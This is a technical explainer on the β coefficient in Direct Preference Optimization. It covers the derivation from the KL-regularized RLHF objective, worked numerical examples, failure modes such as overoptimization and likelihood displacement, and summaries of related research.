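# Regularization Strength in Direct Preference Optimization: What It Does and Does Not Prevent

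## What direct preference training optimises, and how it can go wrong

Direct preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. Developers use it late in training, when they turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model's responses score higher. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method, replaces both steps with a single loss function. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced it in May 2023. Developers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, and developers of open models then adopted DPO widely.

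The DPO loss contains a coefficient, β, which most papers describe as the strength of the regularization that keeps the trained model near the model it started from. Researchers disagree about how well β does this, and the disagreement begins with how the loss is built.

### From preferences to an objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They call the model's distribution over responses a policy and write it as π.

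Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Developers then collect preference pairs. For each prompt, human raters or another model mark one of two responses as chosen and the other as rejected.

DPO turns such choices into a training objective using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model, every response y has a hidden reward r(y), and a judge picks response a over response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking a, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

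RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference:

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and positive otherwise. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for it. The penalty should keep the policy among responses where the reward model is accurate, and it should stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

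### The optimum, and what β does to it

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this expression in place of r(y), the π_ref terms in the objective cancel, and what remains is

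β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is exactly at π = π_opt. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a curt one with reward 0, a plain one with reward 1 and a full one with reward 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

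| | Curt | Plain | Full | Expected reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 10 the optimum barely moves from the reference, but at β = 0.1 it puts almost all the probability on the full response, because one unit of reward then multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β.

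The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and the KL coefficient by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In DPO, the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale, because a reward gap of 1 must correspond to a 73% preference. When judges choose more consistently, the implied gaps are larger, so the same β allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

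### From the optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the optimal policy. DPO uses the same equation to work backwards from any policy to a reward for which that policy is optimal. Up to a constant, that reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), called the implicit reward of response y. The constant, β log Z, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This cancellation makes DPO practical, because computing Z would require an infeasible sum over all possible texts.

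Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. The margin is

Δ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that prediction, averaged over the data:

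−log σ(βΔ)

When training begins, the policy equals the reference, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

Computing the loss requires four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference. Lambert's implementation takes four lines. It does not generate text from the policy or average over the policy's own responses, so it computes no KL divergence. The loss was derived from a problem that included a KL penalty, but only β remains of that penalty in the loss. Several analyses therefore argue that minimising the loss need not enforce the penalty.

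Under ideal conditions this makes no difference. If judges compared all three responses in the example an unlimited number of times, the loss at β = 1 would be lowest with margins of 1 between plain and curt, 1 between full and plain, and 2 between full and curt. Only the β = 1 row of the table has those margins. But this result depends on comparisons that cover every response and a policy that can take any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the link between optimal policy and reward for the "tabular" case, where each response has its own adjustable probability. A neural network instead shares its parameters across all responses, and a preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of possible texts.

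Even the exact optimum can favour the worse response. At β = 10 the curt response is still twice as likely as the full one, although its reward is 2 lower. The full response becomes more likely only when β falls below about 2.2. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that the optimal log-odds of the chosen response equal the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, the optimum does too. They conclude that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only when the optimum favours the chosen response. That seems too strong, since the substitution into Bradley-Terry uses only the reward gap, and they accept that the RLHF optimum would also favour the rejected response. Their condition is still useful for identifying when a correct solution favours the worse response.

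Reference models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tested three reference models built on Llama-3-8B against UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even a reference already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Some of these cases may reflect length more than quality, since longer responses have lower probabilities. The paper also gives an example in which the loss is low but the policy still favours the rejected response. If the reference has log-odds of −3 for the chosen response and training raises them to −1, the margin relative to the reference is 2. At β = 1 the loss has then fallen to 0.13, yet the policy still gives the rejected response almost three times the probability of the chosen one.

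### Which way β points

Here, as in the original derivation, a larger β means stronger regularization, but the literature is inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient and set β = 1/τ, but then give an optimum in which β itself serves as that coefficient. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard loss but associates larger β with stronger updates and smaller β with tighter anchoring to the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also associates large β with a policy that moves aggressively.

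One source of the confusion is mathematical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that β is both the coefficient of the penalty in the original objective and a multiplier of the margin in the DPO loss. A larger β means that a given prediction needs a smaller margin. To predict a 73% preference, the policy must shift its log-odds by only 0.1 at β = 10, but by 10 at β = 0.1. The optimum is therefore closer to the reference when β is large. The reversed reading fits the size of the training steps better, because β also multiplies the gradient.

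It therefore helps to distinguish β from the deviation, which is the KL divergence from the reference that a training run reaches. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that deviation does not fall steadily as β rises. Loss is also a poor guide to deviation because it depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A run with β = 0.1 and a margin of 10 has the same loss as a run with β = 1 and a margin of 1.

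### Reverse KL, forward KL and entropy

The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference's responses. The choice matters most when a policy stops producing responses that the reference produced. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, reverse KL penalises a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference, but not for missing valid ones, which forward KL does penalise.

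In the three-response example, reverse and forward KL are nearly equal at β = 1, at 0.32 and 0.33. At β = 0.1, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 11.4. Reverse KL could hardly go higher, because a policy that always gives the full response has a reverse KL of log(1/0.2), or 1.61. The penalty for dropping the other two responses is therefore bounded, and a large enough reward gap will outweigh it. Forward KL grows without limit as the probability of either of those responses approaches zero.

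Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL towards the distribution of its training examples, which tends to spread probability over everything in the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Using a forward KL as the penalty in RLHF would not necessarily preserve variety, however. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty, and that with weak regularization it tends to be concentrated whether the KL is forward or reverse.

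Entropy measures spread without any reference. It is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's responses, zero for a policy that always answers in the same way and highest when all responses are equally likely. The two ideas are connected:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + E_π[log π_ref(y)]

A reverse KL penalty rewards both entropy and responses that are likely under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from this that regularization prevents collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference could produce. The statement is true but weak, because at β = 0.1 the curt response keeps a probability of about five in a billion, and users would almost never see it.

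### Three failures

Three things can go wrong in training of this kind, and papers often discuss them together.

Overoptimization means that true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. The term comes from RLHF, where a policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and *Direct Preference Optimization* left open what overoptimization would look like without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured it by comparing how far trained policies had moved from the reference model with how often a stronger model preferred their answers.

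Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses during training, even though the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Some displacement is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, which then resemble samples from the reference. In that case, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is approximately the negative of the forward KL. This average cannot be positive, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference.

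Loss of variety, or mode collapse, means that the policy concentrates on a few responses where several are acceptable.

All three are possible because the loss depends on only the two responses in each pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO does not directly constrain their absolute probabilities or how probability is spread over all other outputs. In the example below, a prompt has a chosen response of quality 1, a rejected response of quality 0.5 and one other response that appears in no pair. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. β is 1, and the loss starts at 0.69. Each row shows a policy that training might reach.

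| Failure | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Quality of other | Loss | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement only | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Loss of variety only | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Overoptimization only | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

When only displacement occurs, the chosen response loses probability to an equally good one, leaving probability more evenly split between the two. When only variety is lost, average quality and the probability of the chosen response both rise, but an equally good alternative almost disappears. When only overoptimization occurs, the chosen response becomes more likely and the policy still spreads its probability over several responses, but most of the probability that the rejected response loses goes to a worse one.

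The failures can also occur together. If the other response in the first row had quality 0, average quality would fall from 0.60 to 0.46, and the same policy would show both displacement and overoptimization. The loss would still be 0.44. A developer who watches only the loss cannot tell these cases apart, and a remedy for one failure may not help with another.

Evidence on how far β prevents these failures comes from mathematical analysis, controlled experiments and developers' reports. The mathematical work covers the loss at its minimum, the statistical guarantees a penalty can give, and the effect of individual training steps. Its results are exact but rest on simplified policies or data. In controlled experiments, researchers train the same model repeatedly with different values of β or different references, then measure quality, the probability of chosen responses, variety or particular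 behaviours. These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of β, though often on models much smaller than commercial ones. Developers' reports cover released models trained at full scale, but developers tend to change the data, the loss and β together, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

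## Mathematical analysis of the loss at its minimum

Under ideal conditions, the minimum of the DPO loss is the RLHF optimum, and β controls how far that optimum is from the reference model. Real datasets don't meet these conditions. Pairs are often labeled only once, so one response wins every recorded comparison, and the dataset leaves out nearly all the responses a model could write. Each of these problems removes part of the guarantee that β would otherwise provide.

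### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the KL penalty loses its force as labels become one-sided. Consider a prompt with two responses, one of which wins a fraction p of the comparisons. The average loss is −p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ). Setting its derivative to zero gives the best margin:

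Δ = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p))

If one response is preferred to another with probability p, the DPO loss is lowest at Δ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), where the margin Δ is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model. For p = 0.8, the margin is 1.4 at β = 1 and 14 at β = 0.1, so β controls how far the policy moves. For p = 0.99, the margins are 4.6 and 46. At p = 1, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), which keeps falling as Δ grows and has no minimum at any finite margin, for every β. The same happens with the RLHF objective. Under Bradley-Terry, a response can win with certainty only if its reward is infinitely higher, and no finite penalty outweighs an infinite reward. The losing response ends with probability zero whether β is 0.1 or 100.

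In a small dataset, the labels for a pair can be unanimous even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer a response and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With only one label per pair, the recorded win rate is always 0 or 1, and at the same 80% preference the label favours the less popular response a fifth of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be serious for language models, where possible prompts and responses vastly outnumber the labels. They add that a response that never wins in the data gets a probability of zero at any β, although the data may contain very little evidence against it.

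This result concerns the end point of training, but β still affects the path. Because the loss depends only on βΔ, a run stopped at a given loss has a smaller margin when β is larger, and the paper describes early stopping as a form of regularization. The argument also treats each pair separately. A neural network shares parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can keep the margins finite unless the network has enough capacity to fit every label.

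RLHF uses the same one-sided labels, but its separate reward model provides some accidental protection, which DPO lacks because it doesn't train one. Developers regularize reward models, which in practice underfit the labels and output finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance.

### A loss with a finite target

The difficulty comes from log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. It also weights preferences unevenly. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to it, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced this quantity with the win rate itself and called the result Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In IPO the reward of a response is g(y), the probability that a judge prefers it to a response drawn at random from the distribution behind the data. The objective is still expected reward minus a coefficient, here τ, times the reverse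 KL. As with β, a larger τ means stronger regularization. The optimum has the same form as before, so the best margin between responses a and b is

Δ = (g(a) − g(b))/τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/τ.

Estimating g for every response would be expensive, so IPO works from individual labels. Let I be 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins. The paper proves that the average of (Δ − I/τ)² over randomly sampled pairs differs only by a constant from the average squared distance to the best margin. Each labelled pair then enters the loss in both orders, once with I = 1 and once with I = 0. The average of the two squares is

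½[(Δ − 1/τ)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is a squared loss with its minimum at a margin of Δ = 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 this target is 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds of the chosen response by 148. At τ = 0.5 it is 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The loss rises if the margin exceeds the target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

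With more than two responses, IPO's target margins can conflict. In one of the paper's small training runs, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each, and the reference was uniform. DPO put all the probability on a at every coefficient tested. The margin between a and c must equal the sum of the other two margins, so IPO cannot bring all three to its target of 1/(2τ). Its loss is lowest when the margin is 1/(3τ) between a and b, 1/(3τ) between b and c, and 2/(3τ) between a and c. At τ = 1, this gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At τ = 0.1, a receives 0.96. IPO's coefficient therefore controls the distance from the reference, at least when the data include every response.

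### Margins do not fix probabilities

A margin compares two responses but doesn't measure how likely either one is. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, and therefore the DPO and IPO losses too. The reference policy in the earlier example assigns 0.40 to the chosen response, 0.40 to the rejected one and 0.20 to a response outside the data. At τ = 0.5, the IPO loss is at its minimum when the trained policy assigns them 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20, but also when it assigns them 0.006, 0.002 and 0.992. IPO keeps the ratio of the chosen and rejected probabilities near its reference value without constraining how large those probabilities are.

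Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their proof that IPO has a single minimum requires the data to cover exactly the responses the policy can produce. When they add a third response outside the data, they find infinitely many minima. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the sampling of pairs gives every response a positive probability. Preference datasets for language models fall far short of this coverage. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as a flat plateau. A policy can minimize the DPO loss by matching the true optimum on the responses in the data, and the loss does not depend on how the policy treats the other responses the reference model could have written.

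Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which one judge prefers response a to b, another prefers b to a, and a third response c appears in no pair. If the reference gives a and b equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy does too, at every value of β. A policy that assigns a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore minimizes the loss, as does one that assigns 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.999. If the reference gave c a probability of one in a million, the second policy would have a reverse KL of about 13.8 nats but the same loss as the reference.

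The general proof writes each comparison as a list of numbers, one for every possible response, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends on the policy only through the products of these lists with the log-ratios log(π/π_ref). Responses far outnumber comparisons, so the log-ratios can change in many directions without altering any product. The proof picks a direction that moves probability from responses in the data to an unseen one. Lowering the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor is enough to provide such a direction, as the argument from Jiang and colleagues shows, but the paper treats its existence as the hard condition to meet and uses contradictory labels to meet it. Those labels matter because they give the loss a finite minimum.

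Without a contradiction, the loss has no minimum, and it can approach zero even under a policy that almost never produces the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes that the loss is lowest when the probability of the rejected response is near zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one. In the running example at β = 1, a policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.90 and the rejected one 0.05 has a loss of 0.054, while a policy that gives them 0.001 and 10⁻⁹ has a loss of about 10⁻⁶.

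These results establish which policies could minimise the loss, but not whether training reaches the bad ones. In the example with contradictory labels, training that starts from the reference policy would leave it unchanged, because the margin is already zero. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem that imitates token-by-token generation, with three options at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two sequences, and the network first learned to imitate the preferred one. They then applied DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely. In this case training found the kind of solution that the proof allows, though the network was far simpler than a language model.

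### Unlimited divergence under partial coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can be unsafe even when its implicit rewards are accurate. The proof assumes that, on responses the reference produces, DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward in absolute terms, with a mean squared error of at most ε. This is a stronger assumption than comparisons can justify, since they reveal only differences between rewards.

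Suppose the reference produces only responses a and b, and never c. A policy whose implicit rewards for a and b are each √ε lower than at the RLHF optimum has a mean squared error of exactly ε, so it satisfies the assumption. The lower rewards multiply the probabilities of a and b by exp(−√ε/β). These probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to c. Since the reference gives c a probability of zero, the log-ratio for c is infinite, and so is the reverse KL.

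With ε = 0.01, the share that goes to c is 63% at β = 0.1, 10% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 10. A larger β therefore reduces the leak in this construction, but it cannot bound the divergence, because any leak makes the divergence infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even for a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly. They also show that DPO's forward KL can be arbitrarily large.

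The infinity is an idealisation, since a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference gave c a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, as it might for a long string of nonsense, and a and b had equal rewards. The optimum would then be almost identical to the reference. A policy that put 10% of its probability on c would have a finite reverse KL of about 11.2 nats, but it would still be very far from the optimum.

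According to the theorem, the missing condition is coverage. Under what the paper calls global coverage, no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. Accurate implicit rewards then guarantee a good policy, with a shortfall in the RLHF objective of order C√ε. For language models, C would be astronomically large, because some policy could always put all its probability on a text that the reference almost never writes.

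Even with global coverage, the theorem's guarantee depends on its assumption that the rewards are accurate. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses, unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation, in which the policy has too few parameters to represent the true rewards. The policy DPO learns then depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Comparing the first two responses far more often than the other pairs produces the desired policy, while other proportions move the policy in the opposite direction or leave it unchanged.

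For RLHF, the theorem implies that if the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β. With R = 5, the bound is 10 nats at β = 1 and 100 nats at β = 0.1. These bounds are loose, but β controls them, and DPO has no comparable bound. RLHF has one because it measures the penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty would reflect any probability that moved to c. Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if a reward model could assign c an unlimited reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

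A policy can also improve when probability moves to unseen responses. In a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, Song and colleagues trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was outside the data. Its probability rose during training while that of the preferred responses in the data fell, because the shared features allowed the policy to generalise to the unseen response. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, the average probability of unseen responses also rose, but the training data gave no information about their quality. Real language models generalise between responses, so where the probability goes depends on how well they generalise, which β does not determine.

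Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), estimates the reverse KL, which DPO does not measure, from fresh responses sampled from the current policy. At each step, it adds this estimate, weighted by λ, to the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. The fresh responses need no labels or reward model.

HyPO and DPO were compared on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using two small open models from the Pythia family. Both methods used a β of 0.05, and HyPO used a λ of 0.0001. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL fell from 44.9 with DPO to 27.1 with HyPO, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The same β thus produced quite different deviations from the reference model, depending on whether training also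 measured the KL directly. HyPO also kept the KL lower than DPO when the larger model was trained for five passes through the data.

A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's advantage over DPO is harder to attribute to the KL term in this test, because HyPO also penalised long responses. Sampling also makes HyPO slower to train, with one pass through the data taking 18 hours, compared with 3 hours for DPO. On summarization, HyPO's win rate was below published results for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

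### A penalty on the responses in the data

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the derivation of the DPO loss uses little of the penalty. They consider penalties of the form π_ref(y) · f(t) summed over responses y, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, and other choices of f give other divergences.

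At an optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. For all responses with positive probability, the quantity r(y) − βf′(t) must therefore be the same, where f′ is the derivative of f. Setting it equal for the chosen and rejected responses gives

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βf′(t_w) − βf′(t_l)

For the reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1. The 1s cancel, so the right-hand side is βΔ, which yields the DPO loss. Only the penalty terms for y_w and y_l appear in this step, so a penalty that covered only the responses in the data would lead to the same loss.

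The optimum of that restricted problem looks very different. An unseen response carries no penalty, so at the optimum r(y) − βf′(t) for each response in the data must equal the highest reward among the unseen ones, r_max, provided that the policy gives some probability to an unseen response. For the reverse KL this means

t = (1/e) · exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

If some unseen response is at least as good as those in the data, the exponential is at most 1. Every response in the data then falls to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues call this assumption about unseen responses mild because a prompt usually has only two responses in the data and a vast number outside it.

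The table shows both versions of the penalty applied to the running example, with rewards of 1 for the chosen and unseen responses and 0.5 for the rejected one.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Penalty on all responses, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on the data only, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on all responses, β = 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
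| Penalty on the data only, β = 10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

At each β, the two optima have the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss. Raising β from 1 to 10 moves the optimum under the full penalty close to the reference, but under the restricted penalty the probability of the chosen response stays at 0.15 because the factor of 1/e does not depend on β.

The factor of 1/e arises because t log t has its minimum, which is negative, at t = 1/e. Summed over all responses, the reverse KL can never be negative, because lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others, and the positive terms from the raised responses outweigh the negative ones. A sum over only some of the responses can omit those positive terms, so minimizing the penalty alone lowers each included response to 1/e of its reference probability.

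To avoid forcing responses in the data below their reference probabilities, the divergence needs an f whose minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. Suppose that f is lowest at some ratio c no greater than 1, and that a response in the data has a ratio above c. Reducing that ratio to c and moving the freed probability to the best unseen response lowers the penalty without lowering the expected reward. The original policy therefore cannot be optimal, so an optimal policy gives every response in the data at most c times its reference probability. The derivation of the loss also requires f′(t) to go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which ensures that the optimum gives every response some probability.

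The paper's proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which meets both conditions and has its minimum at t = 1. Its derivative is (log t)/t, so the loss is the DPO loss with β replaced by β/t for each response. When the probability of a chosen response halves, its coefficient doubles, and a further fall increases the loss more.

The condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but the authors say they have not shown that it is sufficient. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it is. The paper considers DPO losses built from convex divergences, for which f′(t) also goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. For any fixed probability of the chosen response, sending the probability of the rejected response to zero minimises these losses, regardless of the reference. SquaredPO's f is not convex, but its derivative has the same limit, so the SquaredPO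 loss also has minima at which the chosen response is very unlikely. Any benefit must therefore come from which minimum training approaches, and only an experiment can determine that.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs (passes through the data), with β = 0.01 for every loss. They compared SquaredPO with DPO and with χPO, an earlier loss whose f has its minimum at 0.57. GPT-4 judged each trained model's summaries against those of the original model.

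| Win rate against the original model | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| After 2 epochs | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| After 4 epochs | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

After one epoch, models trained with the three losses scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. With further training, the DPO model deteriorated badly. The SquaredPO model avoided this decline but never improved much on the original model, so the result shows stability more than successful training.

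The paper also followed individual chosen responses. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but by less, and the most extreme falls disappeared. In a second test, with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct model and the UltraFeedback dataset, the percentages were 35.57% for DPO and 1.64% for SquaredPO, so the near-universal persistence under DPO occurred in only one of the two settings. These percentages count only responses that fell in the first epoch, so they do not show how common falling was. They also do not show whether such falls do any harm.

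Using the same β for every loss also makes the comparison less even than it appears. At β = 0.01, DPO needs a margin of 460 nats to bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the rejected response falls to a hundredth of its reference probability and the chosen response's probability is unchanged, a margin of only 4.6 nats. After that point, SquaredPO puts much less pressure on the policy to keep moving. The experiments did not include DPO at a larger β, so they cannot separate the effect of the new divergence from that of stronger regularization.

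## Statistical theory of stronger and weaker penalties

Even if the implicit rewards are accurate, the DPO loss can have minima far from the reference. In practice, training estimates rewards from a limited number of comparisons, so some estimates will be too high. Optimizing for high reward then shifts the policy towards responses with inflated estimates, which can lower true quality. Researchers use statistical theory to study how many comparisons a method needs to guarantee a good policy, and whether a penalty other than the reverse KL would reduce that number.

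### Coverage and pessimism

Theorists use a coverage coefficient to measure how well a dataset represents a policy's responses. When the responses in the data come from the reference policy, a common version is

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The reference has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference gives that response half the time, and 1,000 if the reference gives it one time in a thousand. A high coefficient means the policy relies on responses that rarely appear in the data.

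A single-policy guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy the developer hopes to match. If a good policy produces mostly well-covered responses, training will find one almost as good, even if the data are sparse elsewhere. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. For language models, this coefficient is so large that the guarantee is almost meaningless, as with the constant in Song and colleagues' global coverage condition. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) treat a single-policy guarantee as the mark of a method that resists overoptimization and point out that DPO has only an all-policy guarantee.

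Methods usually obtain single-policy guarantees through pessimism, which means lowering a response's estimated reward when there is little data about it. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the data contain numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Its algorithm averages the N rewards observed for a response and subtracts √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N), where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

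Suppose one prompt has two responses and δ is 0.1. One response averages 0.6 over 400 ratings, and the other averages 0.9 over four. The algorithm subtracts 0.19 from the first average and 1.92 from the second, which leaves 0.41 and −1.02, so the response with 400 ratings now ranks higher. The algorithm then reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/β), as in RLHF, using the lowered estimates as rewards.

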